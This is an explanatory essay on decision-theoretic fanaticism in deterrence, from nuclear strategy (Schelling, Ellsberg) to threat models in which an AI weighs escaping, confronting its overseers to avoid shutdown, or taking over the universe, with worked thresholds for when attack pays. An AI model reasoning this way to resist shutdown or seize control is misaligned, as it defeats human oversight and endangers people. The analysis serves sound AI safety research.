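# Fanaticism about small probabilities in deterrence

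## What fanaticism and deterrence mean

Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by making the attacker expect to do worse by attacking than by holding back. In the simplest case, one deterrer announces how it will respond to an attack, and one attacker, knowing this, chooses once whether to attack. The two might be states with nuclear weapons, or a company and an AI system that could try to escape the company's control.

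In the textbook case, the attacker weighs a fairly likely gain, such as a province, against a fairly likely loss, such as an army. Fanaticism, in decision theory, is a disposition to let very small chances of very large outcomes settle a choice, and it does not imply zeal. A fanatical attacker might go ahead at odds that would deter anyone else, because the prize would be so large. It might also hold back from an attack that would almost certainly succeed, because of a remote chance of ruin. Maximising expected utility can lead to both kinds of behaviour.

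### Expected utility

Utility is a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the option with the highest sum. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of a gain worth 50 and a 70% chance of a loss worth 40, while refraining is worth 0. The expected utility of attacking is 15 − 28 = −13, so the agent refrains. If the deterrer could threaten a loss of only 20, it would be 15 − 14 = 1, and the agent would attack.

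The rule gives stranger results as the probabilities shrink. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay on the subject, compares several charities. Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and Charity C has a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000, so each saves ten lives in expectation. The series can continue with smaller probabilities and proportionally more lives, down to Charity Z, which has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives. An agent that counts each life equally and maximises the expected number of lives saved prefers Z to A, although Z will almost certainly save nobody.

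That agent treats utility and lives saved as the same thing, but it need not. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) distinguishes expected value, which uses the amount of good in each outcome directly, from expected utility, which allows utility to be any increasing function of that amount. Suppose utility is the square root of the number of lives saved. Charity A then scores 1 and Charity B only about 0.32, so the agent prefers A. But it would prefer B again if B offered more than 10,000 lives at the same 1% chance, because the square root grows without limit. If the agent's utility could never exceed 50, a 1% chance could never be worth more than 0.5 to it, and it would choose A however many lives B offered.

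### Fanaticism

Wilkinson defines fanaticism by comparing two lotteries. The safe one gives a value v with certainty. The risky one gives a value V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise. Fanaticism is the claim that for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite v, there is some finite V large enough to make the risky lottery better than the safe one. An agent is fanatical if its choices follow this pattern.

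The definition of fanaticism fixes the tiny chance ε and the sure good v first, and then requires only that some prize V be large enough for the agent to prefer the gamble. A fanatical agent can therefore turn down a long shot whose prize is too small. If its utility is proportional to value, V must exceed v/ε. For a 10⁻²⁶ chance to beat saving one life for certain, the prize must be more than 10²⁶ lives, and Charity Z offers ten times that many. If the same chance would save only a billion people, the agent saves the one life, as most people would.

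The 0 in the definition is the agent's baseline, and the outcome there may already contain a great deal of good or bad. As Wilkinson notes, only the differences between outcomes count. For an attacker, the natural baseline is what happens if it refrains from attacking.

Wilkinson's illustration is Dyson's Wager. A donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first distributes bednets against malaria and would certainly prevent one death with the money. The second does speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future of the universe and that the physicist Freeman Dyson first proposed as a medium for computation. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, positronium computers might run blissful minds indefinitely. There is a tiny chance that this donation makes the difference between infinitely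 many such lives and none.

By expected value, the research is the better choice at any probability above zero. Wilkinson lowers the chance to one in 10¹⁰⁰, and notes that 10¹⁰⁰ is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The research is still better even if the bednets would save a billion people. He finds this counterintuitive, but goes on to defend fanaticism. A large enough finite number of blissful lives raises the same problem as an infinite prize, provided that the value of an outcome keeps rising with the number of good lives in it.

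The definition covers gains, but deterrence works mainly through losses. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) considers both, asking how much one should give up for a very slim chance of a vast gain, and how much to escape a very slim chance of a vast loss. An agent is fanatical about losses if, for any tiny chance and any finite sacrifice, some loss is bad enough that the agent would make the sacrifice to avoid that chance of it. An agent can be fanatical about gains but not losses, or the reverse. Among agents that maximise expected utility, those whose utility has no upper limit are fanatical about gains, and those whose utility has no lower limit are fanatical about losses. Below, the "gain tail" is the set of very unlikely outcomes in which attacking brings an enormous gain, and the "loss tail" is the set in which it brings an enormous loss, such as devastating retaliation.

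### Unlimited payoffs, finite resources and misjudged odds

Writers often use "fanatical" loosely for any agent that takes long odds. This usage groups together dispositions that a deterrer should respond to differently.

Strict fanaticism about gains requires that payoffs have no upper limit. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from the research organisation Forethought on training AI systems to be cautious about resources, applies this idea to AI rebellion. Some possible payoff would be large enough to make a strictly fanatical system rebel, however much people offered it to cooperate, however sure it was of being paid, and however poor its chances of success.

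The introduction to *Risk-Averse AIs* describes a less extreme agent as an example of the kind of AI that developers should try not to train. This AI tries to get as many paperclips as it can on average, and it can turn resources into paperclips at a fixed rate. It is therefore resource-linear, meaning that each extra unit of resources matters to it as much as the last. In the terms of Mako Yass's essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* (2024), the graph of its utility against the resources it controls is a straight line, while the graph for an agent that cares less about each additional unit would bend downwards. The most it can win is the resources of the universe, which are vast but finite. If it had a 50% chance of seizing them and nothing to lose by failing, it would cooperate only if offered more than half of them.

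By the same arithmetic, a one-in-a-trillion chance would call for an offer of slightly more than a trillionth of the universe. The prize cannot grow beyond the whole universe to make up for worsening odds, so for any cost of attacking, some chances are too small to be worth taking. If the whole universe were worth 10³⁰ units and an attack cost 10⁶ (both figures invented), the agent would ignore any chance of success below 10⁻²⁴. Above that threshold, it would behave like a strictly fanatical agent with the same utilities. A deterrer might never meet odds low enough to tell the two apart, but a strictly fanatical agent has no such threshold that holds across all possible prizes.

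Somebody who buys a lottery ticket because he thinks he will probably win has the odds wrong, which is not fanaticism in either sense. Wilkinson collects findings from psychology on how badly people handle small probabilities. People overestimate some chances because examples come easily to mind, underestimate others out of optimism, and often ignore small chances altogether. In one study, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

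A deterrer can try to correct mistakes of this sort. If an attacker overrates its chances, evidence about the strength of the defences may change its mind. But a fanatical agent may already agree with the deterrer about every probability, in which case there is no error to correct.

### Deterrence by punishment

An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and strategy, describes two ways to deter an attacker. Punishment means inflicting pain that exceeds the benefits of attacking. The economist Thomas Schelling called this pain "cost". Denial means making the target too difficult to take and hold, so that the attacker has less to gain.

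Nuclear deterrence relies heavily on the threat of punishment, so the deterrer must be able to retaliate after being attacked. Strategists call this ability a second-strike capability. It requires that enough weapons survive the attack, for instance on submarines, to devastate the attacker in return. Without it, an attacker might hope to disarm the deterrer in a single strike and escape retaliation.

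The attacker must also believe that the punishment depends on whether it attacks. If it expects devastation whatever it does, the prospect gives it no reason to refrain. And it must think the deterrer might carry out the threat, which it may doubt because retaliation can ruin the side that retaliates.

### When the agent attacks

One inequality brings these pieces together. Suppose that an attack may lead to an enormous gain of size G or an enormous loss of size L, both in units of utility. Let p₁ be the probability of the gain if the agent attacks and p₀ its probability if the agent refrains, and let q₁ and q₀ be the same for the loss. Let c be the ordinary cost of attacking, meaning everything else that the attack costs the agent on balance, from equipment to the reprisals that it can count on. Then:

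- expected utility of attacking = p₁·G − q₁·L − c
- expected utility of refraining = p₀·G − q₀·L

Subtract the second line from the first, and write Δp for p₁ − p₀ and Δq for q₁ − q₀. The agent attacks if

**Δp·G > Δq·L + c**

Probabilities matter only insofar as attacking changes them. If an agent faces a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe whether it attacks or not, Δq is zero and the catastrophe does not affect its decision, however terrible it would be. Δq can also be negative. A state that expects its enemy to strike first may believe that attacking now lowers its own chance of ruin, in which case the loss tail favours attacking. A deterrer that relies on punishment tries to raise Δq or L, or to raise c with milder penalties, while one that relies on denial tries mainly to lower Δp.

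To compare the terms, suppose G and L are both 10³⁰. Attacking raises the chance of the gain by Δp = 10⁻¹², one in a trillion, and the chance of the loss by Δq = 10⁻¹¹, ten times as much. The ordinary cost c is 10⁶. The table gives this case first, then three variations.

| Case | Gain term Δp·G | Loss term plus cost Δq·L + c | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tails | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ + 10⁶ | Refrains |
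| No loss tail | 10¹⁸ | 10⁶ | Attacks |
| Δq reduced to 10⁻¹³ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ + 10⁶ | Attacks |
| G and L both only 10⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² + 10⁶ | Refrains |

With both tails included, the agent refrains because the loss term is ten times the gain term. Without the loss tail, it attacks because the gain term is a trillion times the ordinary cost, c. Raising c a thousandfold, to 10⁹, would not change the agent's choice in either of the first two rows. To stop the agent in the second row by ordinary means, a deterrer would have to raise c to 10¹⁸. In the last row, no outcome is better than 10⁹ or worse than −10⁹ for the agent, so both tails shrink to fractions of a unit and the ordinary cost alone keeps it from attacking.

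In the first and third rows, the decision depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger. Because G and L are equal, the agent attacks only if attacking raises the chance of the gain by more than it raises the chance of the loss. The ordinary cost shifts that threshold by only 10⁻²⁴. The stakes are finite, so a resource-linear agent with stakes this large would make the same choices. But an agent that wants only resources and has few of them cannot lose more than it has, so its L would be far below 10³⁰.

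## How a tiny chance of an enormous gain can defeat deterrence

If an agent wants only resources and has few of them, a very small chance of winning a vast amount may be enough to make it attack. The argument rests on four premises:

1. The prize is vast compared with what the agent would have if it refrained.
2. The agent is resource-linear, so further resources do not diminish in value.
3. A failed attack costs the agent at most what it holds.
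4. The attack has some chance of success.

How small a chance is enough depends on how much the agent would keep by refraining.

### The share threshold

Count resources as shares of everything there is to win, so that the whole prize is 1. Suppose the agent keeps a share s if it refrains. If it attacks, it takes everything with probability p and otherwise ends up with nothing. A resource-linear agent compares two expected shares:

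- expected share from attacking = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- expected share from refraining = s

So it attacks if **p > s**. The general inequality for attacking gives the same condition. Attacking gains 1 − s with probability p and loses s with probability 1 − p, so the inequality is p(1 − s) > (1 − p)s, which simplifies to p > s.

Suppose the prize is 10²² stars (an invented figure) and s, the share the agent keeps if it doesn't attack, is one trillionth, or ten billion stars. If the agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of taking everything, attacking gives it an expected ten trillion stars, a thousand times what it would keep. It attacks, although it will almost certainly lose all ten billion. If s is one half, the same agent refrains even with a 49% chance of taking everything. Its attitude to risk is the same in both cases, but it has far more to lose in the second.

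Punishment can raise the threshold for attacking no higher than s. If a failed attacker keeps a share f, the agent attacks when p > (s − f)/(1 − f). If the agent has a trillionth and would keep half of it after failing, the threshold is about half a trillionth. Confiscating everything raises the threshold to a trillionth, and the deterrer then has nothing left to take. It can still lower p by strengthening its defences, or raise s by giving the agent more to lose.

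### Where the premises hold

An agent that would keep nothing anyway has the least to lose by attacking. In an example from *Risk-Averse AIs*, an AI that began making paperclips while still under human control would soon face modification or shutdown. Its s is close to zero, so almost any chance of success is enough to make an attack worthwhile. But some agents can end up with something worse than nothing. The same report gives the example of an AI that also wants to prevent red paperclips from existing. If its attack failed, it could face a world full of them, which would be worse for it than losing all its resources.

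The chance of success, p, is rarely exactly zero, because an agent can seldom rule out every way an attack might work. But a resource-linear agent has reason to attack only if p exceeds s. Strong defences can keep p below one half, but keeping it below one trillionth is much harder, because the agent must allow for errors in its own assessment of the defences. An attack could be justified even if only one in a billion such assessments wrongly concluded that success was impossible. The agent may still wait if it expects a better chance later.

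The premise most open to doubt is that value does not diminish. In *Fanaticism in AI*, Jake argues that superintelligent systems will be fanatical because they will be instrumentally rational, which he takes to mean maximising expected utility. A commenter replied that such systems will probably either have bounded utility or be fanatical, since they may not share human intuitions about which utility functions are acceptable. Jake agreed that both were possible and leaned towards fanaticism, but admitted that this view was unsubstantiated. The commenter's conclusion is safer, because an agent can maximise expected utility whether or not its utility is bounded.

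Carl Shulman, in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, argues that most AI systems would care less and less about additional resources. He claims that diverse utility functions lead to risk aversion over resources, "save for a narrow class of exceptions". Anna Salamon presented this work in a ten-minute conference talk and credited it mostly to Shulman. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, she points to human preferences as evidence that such risk aversion is common. Offered a choice between a happy life in the United States for certain and a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting 10¹⁰⁰ years, most people apparently choose the certain life. Salamon would take the gamble, but she expects that most people who agree with her would refuse if the chance were as low as one in 10²⁰.

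This is weak evidence about AI, because a trained system's preferences may not resemble human ones. Counting possible utility functions also doesn't show which ones training tends to produce. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that frontier training may well produce AIs that value large quantities of resources highly and hide their goals during training.

The argument also doesn't require value to be strictly proportional to resources. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its share, s. It attacks if p > √s, so for a share of one trillionth the threshold is one millionth. That is a million times higher than the threshold for a resource-linear agent, but the square-root agent would still attack at odds that would deter most people.

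### The price of peace

A deterrer that cannot punish any harder may try offering the agent resources in exchange for peace. To deter a resource-linear agent, the share offered, s, must exceed the agent's chance of winning, p. In the example from *Risk-Averse AIs*, developers must therefore offer more than half the universe to an AI with a 50% chance of takeover. *Risk-Averse AIs* gives three reasons why that is a problem. More than half the universe would be devoted to paperclips, an AI with so many resources might soon be able to seize the rest, and the AI might not believe the offer.

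People must offer the AI more if it doubts that they will keep their promise. If it thinks they will do so with probability r, they must offer a share greater than p/r. With a 50% chance of takeover and an r of 60%, that is more than 83% of the universe. If r is 50% or lower, even the whole universe is not enough. Salamon describes the same limit on deals with a powerful AI, which has no reason to trade once its chance of escape exceeds its chance of receiving the reward. She notes that people can make smaller promises more credible, especially those they can keep quickly. However, small promises are of little use with an agent that wants half the universe.

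The transfer can also make an attack more attractive. Suppose people hand over 51% of the universe, and the AI's new wealth raises its chance of taking the rest from 50% to 70%. Since 70% is more than 51%, the AI does better by attacking. To keep the peace, people would have to prevent the transfer from adding so much to the AI's power.

A risk-neutral AI can require an enormous payment to accept even a slightly lower chance of takeover. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that could do a useful task, but would lower its takeover chance from 50% to 49% by doing so. If the AI is risk-neutral, people would have to promise it almost 2% of the universe. The figure follows if the payment adds to the AI's resources only when takeover fails, since an AI that succeeds has everything anyway. The AI then accepts a share x if 0.49 + 0.51x > 0.50, so x must be more than about 1.96%. *Risk-Averse AIs* puts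 the payment needed for the same task at about $2 for one strongly risk-averse AI.

According to the abstract of Shulman (2010), *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, an AI that is less likely to succeed has less motive for conflict. A smaller share of the universe would therefore be enough to deter it. But if the universe holds 10²² stars, deterring an AI with a one-in-a-trillion chance of taking them all would still require offering it more than ten billion stars, which nobody can hand over today. One star would be a share of only 10⁻²², which is too little. A deal that leaves both sides better off may therefore be possible in theory long before anyone can deliver it.

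Bargaining theory explains why such bargains normally exist. Its main result, according to *The puzzle of war*, an essay on international relations, is that reasonable states usually prefer a negotiated settlement to a mutually destructive war. Suppose an AI and humanity each have a 50% chance of winning, both are risk-neutral, and fighting would destroy a tenth of everything. Each side expects 45% from war, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than 45%. The destruction lowers the share the AI would need in order to settle from 50% to 45%, which is still enormous.

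*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) argues that two of the political scientist James Fearon's explanations for why bargaining fails, private information and commitment problems, are especially likely to apply between AI and humans. People may struggle to measure an AI's capabilities or interpret its workings, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. If an AI puts its chance of victory at 60%, people who put it at 20% may offer the AI 25% of what is at stake and believe they are being generous. The AI would do better, by its own estimate, to attack.

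### When refraining is risky too

An AI may also doubt that it will keep its share if it refrains, because people might shut it down later. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models this choice over time. The AI earns a reward at every step until people shut it down, which they do with a fixed probability h at each step. It can instead confront them, paying a one-off cost C, and then earn the same reward forever without any risk of shutdown. It multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor γ, so a γ close to 1 means that it cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. With a reward of 1 per step, the values are:

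- never confronting = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h))
- confronting at once = γ/(1 − γ) − C

With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, never confronting is worth 50.25 and confronting is worth 99 − C, so the AI confronts if the cost C is below 48.75 steps' worth of reward. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, it confronts if the cost is below about 3.74. When confrontation costs nothing, the AI confronts if γ exceeds (1 − √h)/(1 − h), where h is the chance of shutdown per step. This threshold is about 0.91 for a 1% chance of shutdown. An AI with γ = 0.5 would not confront at a 50% chance of shutdown, even at no cost, because it cares too little about the future that confronting would secure.

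Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds, so the model doesn't cover how an AI would respond to long odds. Suppose instead that confrontation succeeds with probability p and otherwise leads to immediate shutdown, and that confronting itself carries no penalty. In the example with γ = 0.99, the AI confronts if 99p > 50.25, which requires slightly better than even odds. A 1% risk of shutdown at each step therefore does not lead this AI to gamble on a tiny chance.

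A much more patient AI would gamble. With γ = 0.999999 and the same 1% risk, a secure future is worth almost a million steps of reward, while never confronting is worth about 100. The threshold therefore falls to about one in 10,000. Taking over gives this AI no extra resources per step, so the gain is enormous only because the AI values a very long future. As γ approaches 1, the threshold approaches zero.

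Saklakov also argues that if people know an AI would gain by confronting them, their best move is to shut it down first. An AI that expects this has even less to gain by waiting. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible unless confrontation would leave the AI worse off.

### Agents that want a limited number of copies

Salamon's talk begins with an AI confined to a box. The AI estimates that if it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of gaining control of the universe and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down. If it cooperates, it receives a reward. A resource-linear AI would stay in the box only if it were offered more than 80% of the universe. An AI that can be satisfied with smaller rewards might accept far less, provided that it trusted people to deliver them.

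To see how much an AI's goals matter, Salamon considers agents that value each copy of a particular genome equally, up to n copies, and place no value on any more. The agent chooses between a trillionth of the universe for certain and a 10% chance of all of it. Let N be the number of copies the whole universe's resources could produce. The first and last rows of the table are Salamon's cases, and the middle row is an intermediate case added here.

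| Maximum wanted, n | Copies from a certain trillionth | Expected copies from a 10% chance of everything | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| N/10¹² | N/10¹² | N/10¹³ | Takes the trillionth |
| N/10⁶ | N/10¹² | N/10⁷ | Gambles |
| N | N/10¹² | N/10 | Gambles |

An agent with a small n gains nothing from conquest, because the trillionth already provides every copy it wants. When n is as many copies as the universe could provide, the gamble is worth a hundred billion times as much as the certain share. The middle agent also gambles, although it wants only a millionth as many copies.

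If the agent's target n is no more than N, the agent attacks when its chance of success exceeds the fraction of n it could reach by refraining. It refuses a 10% chance only if n is less than ten times what it could produce with the trillionth it gets by refraining. A limit on what an agent wants therefore helps a deterrer only if the limit is fairly close to what the deterrer can offer.

### Strange physics as a rival long shot

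Salamon's remaining case is an agent whose n is far larger than the universe could supply. This agent need not be the most aggressive of all, even though conquering everything would leave it far from its target, because it has other long shots to consider. Suppose there is a 10⁻²⁰ chance that unfamiliar physics, perhaps involving wormholes, would give it the resources for 10²⁰⁰ copies. That chance is worth 10¹⁸⁰ copies in expectation. If the ordinary universe could supply 10⁵⁰ copies (an invented figure), the agent would care about that universe almost entirely as a means of doing physics.

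Whether the agent attacks then depends on how much conquest would help its research. Let p be the attack's chance of success, f(s) the agent's chance of reaching the new resources if it keeps a share s of the ordinary universe, and f(1) its chance if it controls everything. If a failed attack would end its research, the agent attacks when p·f(1) > f(s), which means **p > f(s)/f(1)**.

Salamon points out that an agent's ability to do physics experiments does not grow in proportion to how much of the universe it controls. Suppose an agent with a trillionth of the universe can run nearly all the useful experiments, and so has 90% of the chance of the enormous gain that it would have with the whole universe. It will then attack only if its chance of victory is above 90%. The agent is as fanatical as before, but attacking would risk the chance it already has for one that is only slightly better.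 In the general inequality, the probability of the gain if the agent refrains is no longer close to zero compared with the probability if it attacks.

The same reasoning favours attack if the decisive experiment is very large. If it needed the resources of a whole galaxy and the agent had only one star, f(s) would be zero and any chance of conquest would be worth taking. A deterrer could create the same problem by banning the research. If the chance of success instead grew in direct proportion to resources, the threshold would return to s.

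An agent that has most of what it needs for its experiments still wants more. *An AGI's repugnant physics experiment*, a short story that links to Salamon's talk, imagines an AI with roughly utilitarian values that sees a slim chance of expanding beyond the known universe. It spends all the available resources in the universe on improving its understanding of physics. Nobody in the story stands in its way, so it risks nothing by taking more. The agent with the 90% threshold keeps the peace while fighting is too risky, but it would behave the same way as the AI in the story once its chance of victory rose to 95%.

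Salamon claims only that such an agent "may well" be fairly risk-averse, and her argument cannot guarantee that it will be. A strictly fanatical agent, with no maximum n, would also consider less likely theories with larger payoffs. A 10⁻³⁰ chance of 10³⁰⁰ copies would be worth far more to it than the wormhole. The agent might attack if seizing the Earth were the best way to pursue that chance, and fanaticism alone does not determine whether it is.

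### Whether physics limits the prize

One objection to the whole argument is that an attacker can win only what physics allows, which may be finite.

If the agent is certain of this limit and its utility is proportional to resources, it follows the share threshold, like any resource-linear agent. It is still strictly fanatical, because it would accept worse odds for a larger prize, but it believes no larger prize exists. The limit does not restore ordinary deterrence, because an agent that would keep only a trillionth of the universe by not attacking still attacks at odds of one in a billion.

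However, certainty about physics is a strong assumption. An agent might be almost sure that the universe is finite and still give a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to theories on which it is infinite. If the agent's utility has no upper limit, those theories can dominate its decision, as the wormhole did. A physical limit therefore constrains such an agent only if the agent is completely certain of that limit. A limit in the agent's utility function would not depend on its beliefs about physics.

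Even without a physical limit, a tiny chance of an enormous gain does not necessarily make the agent more aggressive. If there is a small chance that everyone's resources will turn out to be 10¹⁵⁰ times more productive than they seem, the value of what the agent would keep and the value of what it could win grow by the same factor, so the threshold is still s. The threshold falls only if conquest would improve the agent's access to the new resources by more than it increases its share of the old ones.

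## How a tiny chance of an enormous loss can restrain an attacker

A very small chance of ruin can stop an agent from launching an attack that would almost certainly succeed. In an invented example, an attack would bring a benefit of 10⁶ units of utility but raise the chance of losing 10³⁰ units by one in a trillion. The expected loss is 10¹⁸, a trillion times the benefit, so an agent that maximises expected utility would not attack. It would attack only if the added chance of the loss were below 10⁻²⁴.

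This argument reverses the one about enormous gains, but it needs the extra premise that the agent has something enormous to lose. The argument about gains doesn't need a similar premise, because even an agent with almost nothing can hope to win an enormous amount.

### What an agent has to lose

An agent may already hold a vast share of what it wants. By the share threshold, a resource-linear agent that would keep a share s by refraining will attack only if its chance of failure is at most 1 − s. If it holds all but a millionth of the universe, it won't fight for the last millionth unless its chance of failure is at most one in a million.

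The agent doesn't have to hold the share yet. An AI that owns nothing today but is sure of receiving half the universe later has half the universe to lose, as long as attacking would forfeit it. It has less to lose if it is less confident that people will deliver the share.

An agent can also have a lot to lose if it assigns negative value to some outcomes. *Risk-Averse AIs* gives the example of an AI that wants paperclips but hates red ones. Suppose that each blue paperclip is worth 1 to it and each red one −1, and that it has none of either. An attack has a one-in-a-million chance of producing 10²⁰ blue paperclips, worth 10¹⁴ in expectation. An AI that cared only about blue paperclips would attack. But if the attack also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing 10²⁰ red ones, the expected loss would be 10¹⁷, and the AI that hates red ones would refrain. The calculation is the same whether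 the red paperclips would come from a deliberate threat or an accident.

An agent at its utility floor meets neither condition. If it wants only blue paperclips and has no prospect of any, nothing anyone does can make it worse off. A poor agent isn't necessarily at its floor, since it may dread something worse than poverty, and a rich agent whose floor is at zero resources may be far above it. The distance to the floor is the largest loss that any punishment can inflict. If that distance is 10 units, a one-in-a-trillion chance of the worst possible punishment lowers the agent's expected utility by a hundred-billionth of a unit, which almost any benefit outweighs.

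States can come closer to this position than one might expect. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), a short paper on the conditions for nuclear deterrence, Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, cites a warning from the strategist Albert Wohlstetter that peace could look very bad to a government under abnormal conditions. Wohlstetter also pointed out that a surprise attack might cripple American forces so badly that their retaliation would do less damage than Russia had already suffered in its history. A government facing both conditions might prefer war to peace even though its enemy had nuclear weapons.

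### The highest chance of retaliation an attacker will accept

Suppose an attack has only two possible results. Either it brings victory, worth G, or it brings retaliation, which costs L. Refraining is worth 0. If the chance of retaliation is q, the expected utility of attacking is (1 − q)G − qL. This is above zero only if

**q < G/(G + L)**

Strategists call this limit the attacker's critical risk, a term associated with Ellsberg's work on coercion. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a March 1959 lecture that RAND later published, treats deterrence and blackmail as the same game. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can then accept that choice or punish it. A threat can work even if the victim doubts it, as long as the victim thinks punishment is likely enough.

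Schelling (1980) derives the same limit in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. If unpunished defiance is worth 1 and punishment is a loss of X, the chance of punishment must exceed 1/(1 + X) to deter defiance. The table gives the limit for several sizes of loss.

| Loss compared with gain | Highest chance of retaliation the attacker accepts |
|---|---|
| L is a millionth of G | 99.9999% |
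| L = G | 50% |
| L = 19 × G | 5% |
| L is a million times G | About one in a million |
| L is a trillion times G | About one in a trillion |

A tiny chance of an enormous loss restrains an attacker only if the loss is also enormous compared with the gain. If the loss L equals the gain G, the deterrer needs at least an even chance of retaliating, whether both are worth 10 or 10³⁰. If G is a million times L, the attacker goes ahead even with a 99.9% chance of retaliation, so the deterrer would have to make retaliation almost certain.

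In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg uses "critical risk" for a different probability, the chance of an enemy first strike above which a state would rather strike first itself. He assigns the state one utility for peace, a lower one for striking first and, typically, a still lower one for being struck first. The critical risk is then:

(utility of peace − utility of striking first) / (utility of peace − utility of being struck first)

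Suppose, with invented figures, that a state values peace at 0, striking first at −50 and being struck first at −100. It strikes if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 50%. If the enemy's retaliatory forces become so vulnerable that the value of striking first rises to −5, the threshold falls to 5%, and an ambiguous radar warning might be enough to start a war.

Ellsberg applied this to a plan to base unprotected, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. The missiles would add little to American retaliation, because the Soviet Union could destroy most of them in a surprise attack. But they would make an American first strike more effective, and so make waiting more dangerous for the Soviet Union. Its critical risk would fall, and it might also think an American attack more likely. Ellsberg favoured weapons, such as missiles on submarines, that could survive an attack but would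 not greatly improve a first strike.

This effect can be extreme for an agent that could suffer an enormous loss. If the agent loses 10 by striking first and 10⁹ by being struck first, it attacks once it thinks the chance of an enemy strike is above one in 100 million. Here the small chance of an enormous loss favours attack, because attacking makes that loss less likely.

### Threats that leave something to chance

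A deterrer that threatens a war in which it would also suffer has a credibility problem. Schelling notes that saying one *may* retaliate normally amounts to admitting that one has kept the option not to. The attacker can then guess that, when the time comes, the deterrer will prefer not to retaliate, since doing so would hurt it too.

Schelling's solution is a threat whose outcome the deterrer does not fully control. In one of his examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and tells him to throw the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker knows the driver doesn't want to crash, but at that speed they might crash anyway, and only the hitchhiker can end the danger.

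International crises can work the same way. When one side makes an aggressive move, both put their forces on alert, and an accident, a false alarm or panic becomes more likely to start a general war. The aggressor can fear this even if it is sure that its enemy would never choose such a war. Limited wars also raise this risk, and Schelling argues that this is partly why they are useful. He compares Western forces in Europe to a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of a general war rises as the attacker crosses more of them.

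A partial threat also costs the deterrer less if it fails. Some attackers will go ahead whatever the threat, because they have misunderstood it, have already committed themselves or have unusual preferences. Schelling calls the chance of this P. Suppose the deterrer gains 1 if the attacker holds back, gets 0 if the attack goes unpunished, and loses Y if it retaliates. If it threatens to retaliate with probability π, the threat is worth:

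(1 − P) − P·π·Y

In an invented example, P = 10%, Y = 19, and the attacker also considers retaliation 19 times as bad as victory is good. A threat of certain retaliation is worth 0.9 − 1.9 = −1 to the deterrer, who would do better to make no threat. A threat with slightly more than a one-in-twenty chance of retaliation deters the same attackers and is worth about 0.8. The deterrer's best choice is the lowest probability of retaliation that exceeds the attacker's critical risk.

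As Schelling points out, the formula assumes that attackers are like burglars of two kinds, those who steal for money and can be deterred, and those who steal for fun and don't respond to any available threat. If burglars vary more gradually, each reduction in the chance of punishment leads a few more of them to steal. A deterrer that doesn't know its opponent's values may therefore need a margin above the minimum.

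### How a shared risk of war differs from one in a trillion

Schelling's illustrations use odds such as one in twenty. He describes the risk of a wider war over Quemoy, an island held by the Chinese Nationalists just off the mainland, as numerically small but "appreciable". According to the table, a one-in-twenty chance of war deters anyone who thinks war is more than 19 times as bad as victory is good. Most governments would presumably put that ratio far higher when comparing nuclear war with winning a province. Restraint at these odds therefore does not require fanaticism, and even an agent whose utility has a lower limit can be deterred if that limit is low enough.

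A 10⁻¹² chance of a loss deters an attacker only if the loss matters to it at least a trillion times as much as the gain. Very few ordinary disputes have stakes that unequal, except for an attacker that is close to fanatical about losses.

The two risks also differ in how an opponent comes to believe in them. During a crisis, both sides can see alerts, troop movements and the use of new weapons, and conclude that the danger has grown. Schelling notes that a government can't simply announce that its readiness for all-out war has risen from 2% to 7%. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control. No manoeuvre could show an opponent that the chance of ruin had risen from one to two in a trillion, and the opponent's own estimate would probably be less precise than that, so an agent who acts on such a small chance must estimate it from theory.

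In Schelling's cases, the opponent can end the extra danger by withdrawing, which gives it a reason to do so. Until then, the deterrer has to share the danger. A one-in-twenty chance of nuclear war is a terrible risk to bear, while a deterrer that isn't fanatical would hardly notice a chance of one in a trillion. If a deterrer did face an agent restrained by such a small chance, it could deter that agent with a risk that hardly mattered to itself.

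Some critics doubt that impersonal chance is the main source of danger in a nuclear crisis. In a co-written article on the psychology of nuclear brinkmanship, McDermott stresses that leaders must consciously choose to use nuclear weapons. Emotions can introduce chance into that choice in ways that rational cost-benefit theories do not predict. An angry leader might retaliate when a calm one would not, which makes the threat of retaliation more believable, but an angry opponent might also ignore that threat.

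### Schell's infinite stake

In *The Fate of the Earth*, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) makes an argument about nuclear war that is nearly fanatical in form. He grants that a nuclear war might not lead to human extinction. But he argues that extinction would end every human purpose for all time, so the stake is, "humanly speaking, infinite", and a fraction of infinity is still infinity. He concludes that people have no right to gamble with extinction and must, morally, treat the possibility of it as though it were a certainty.

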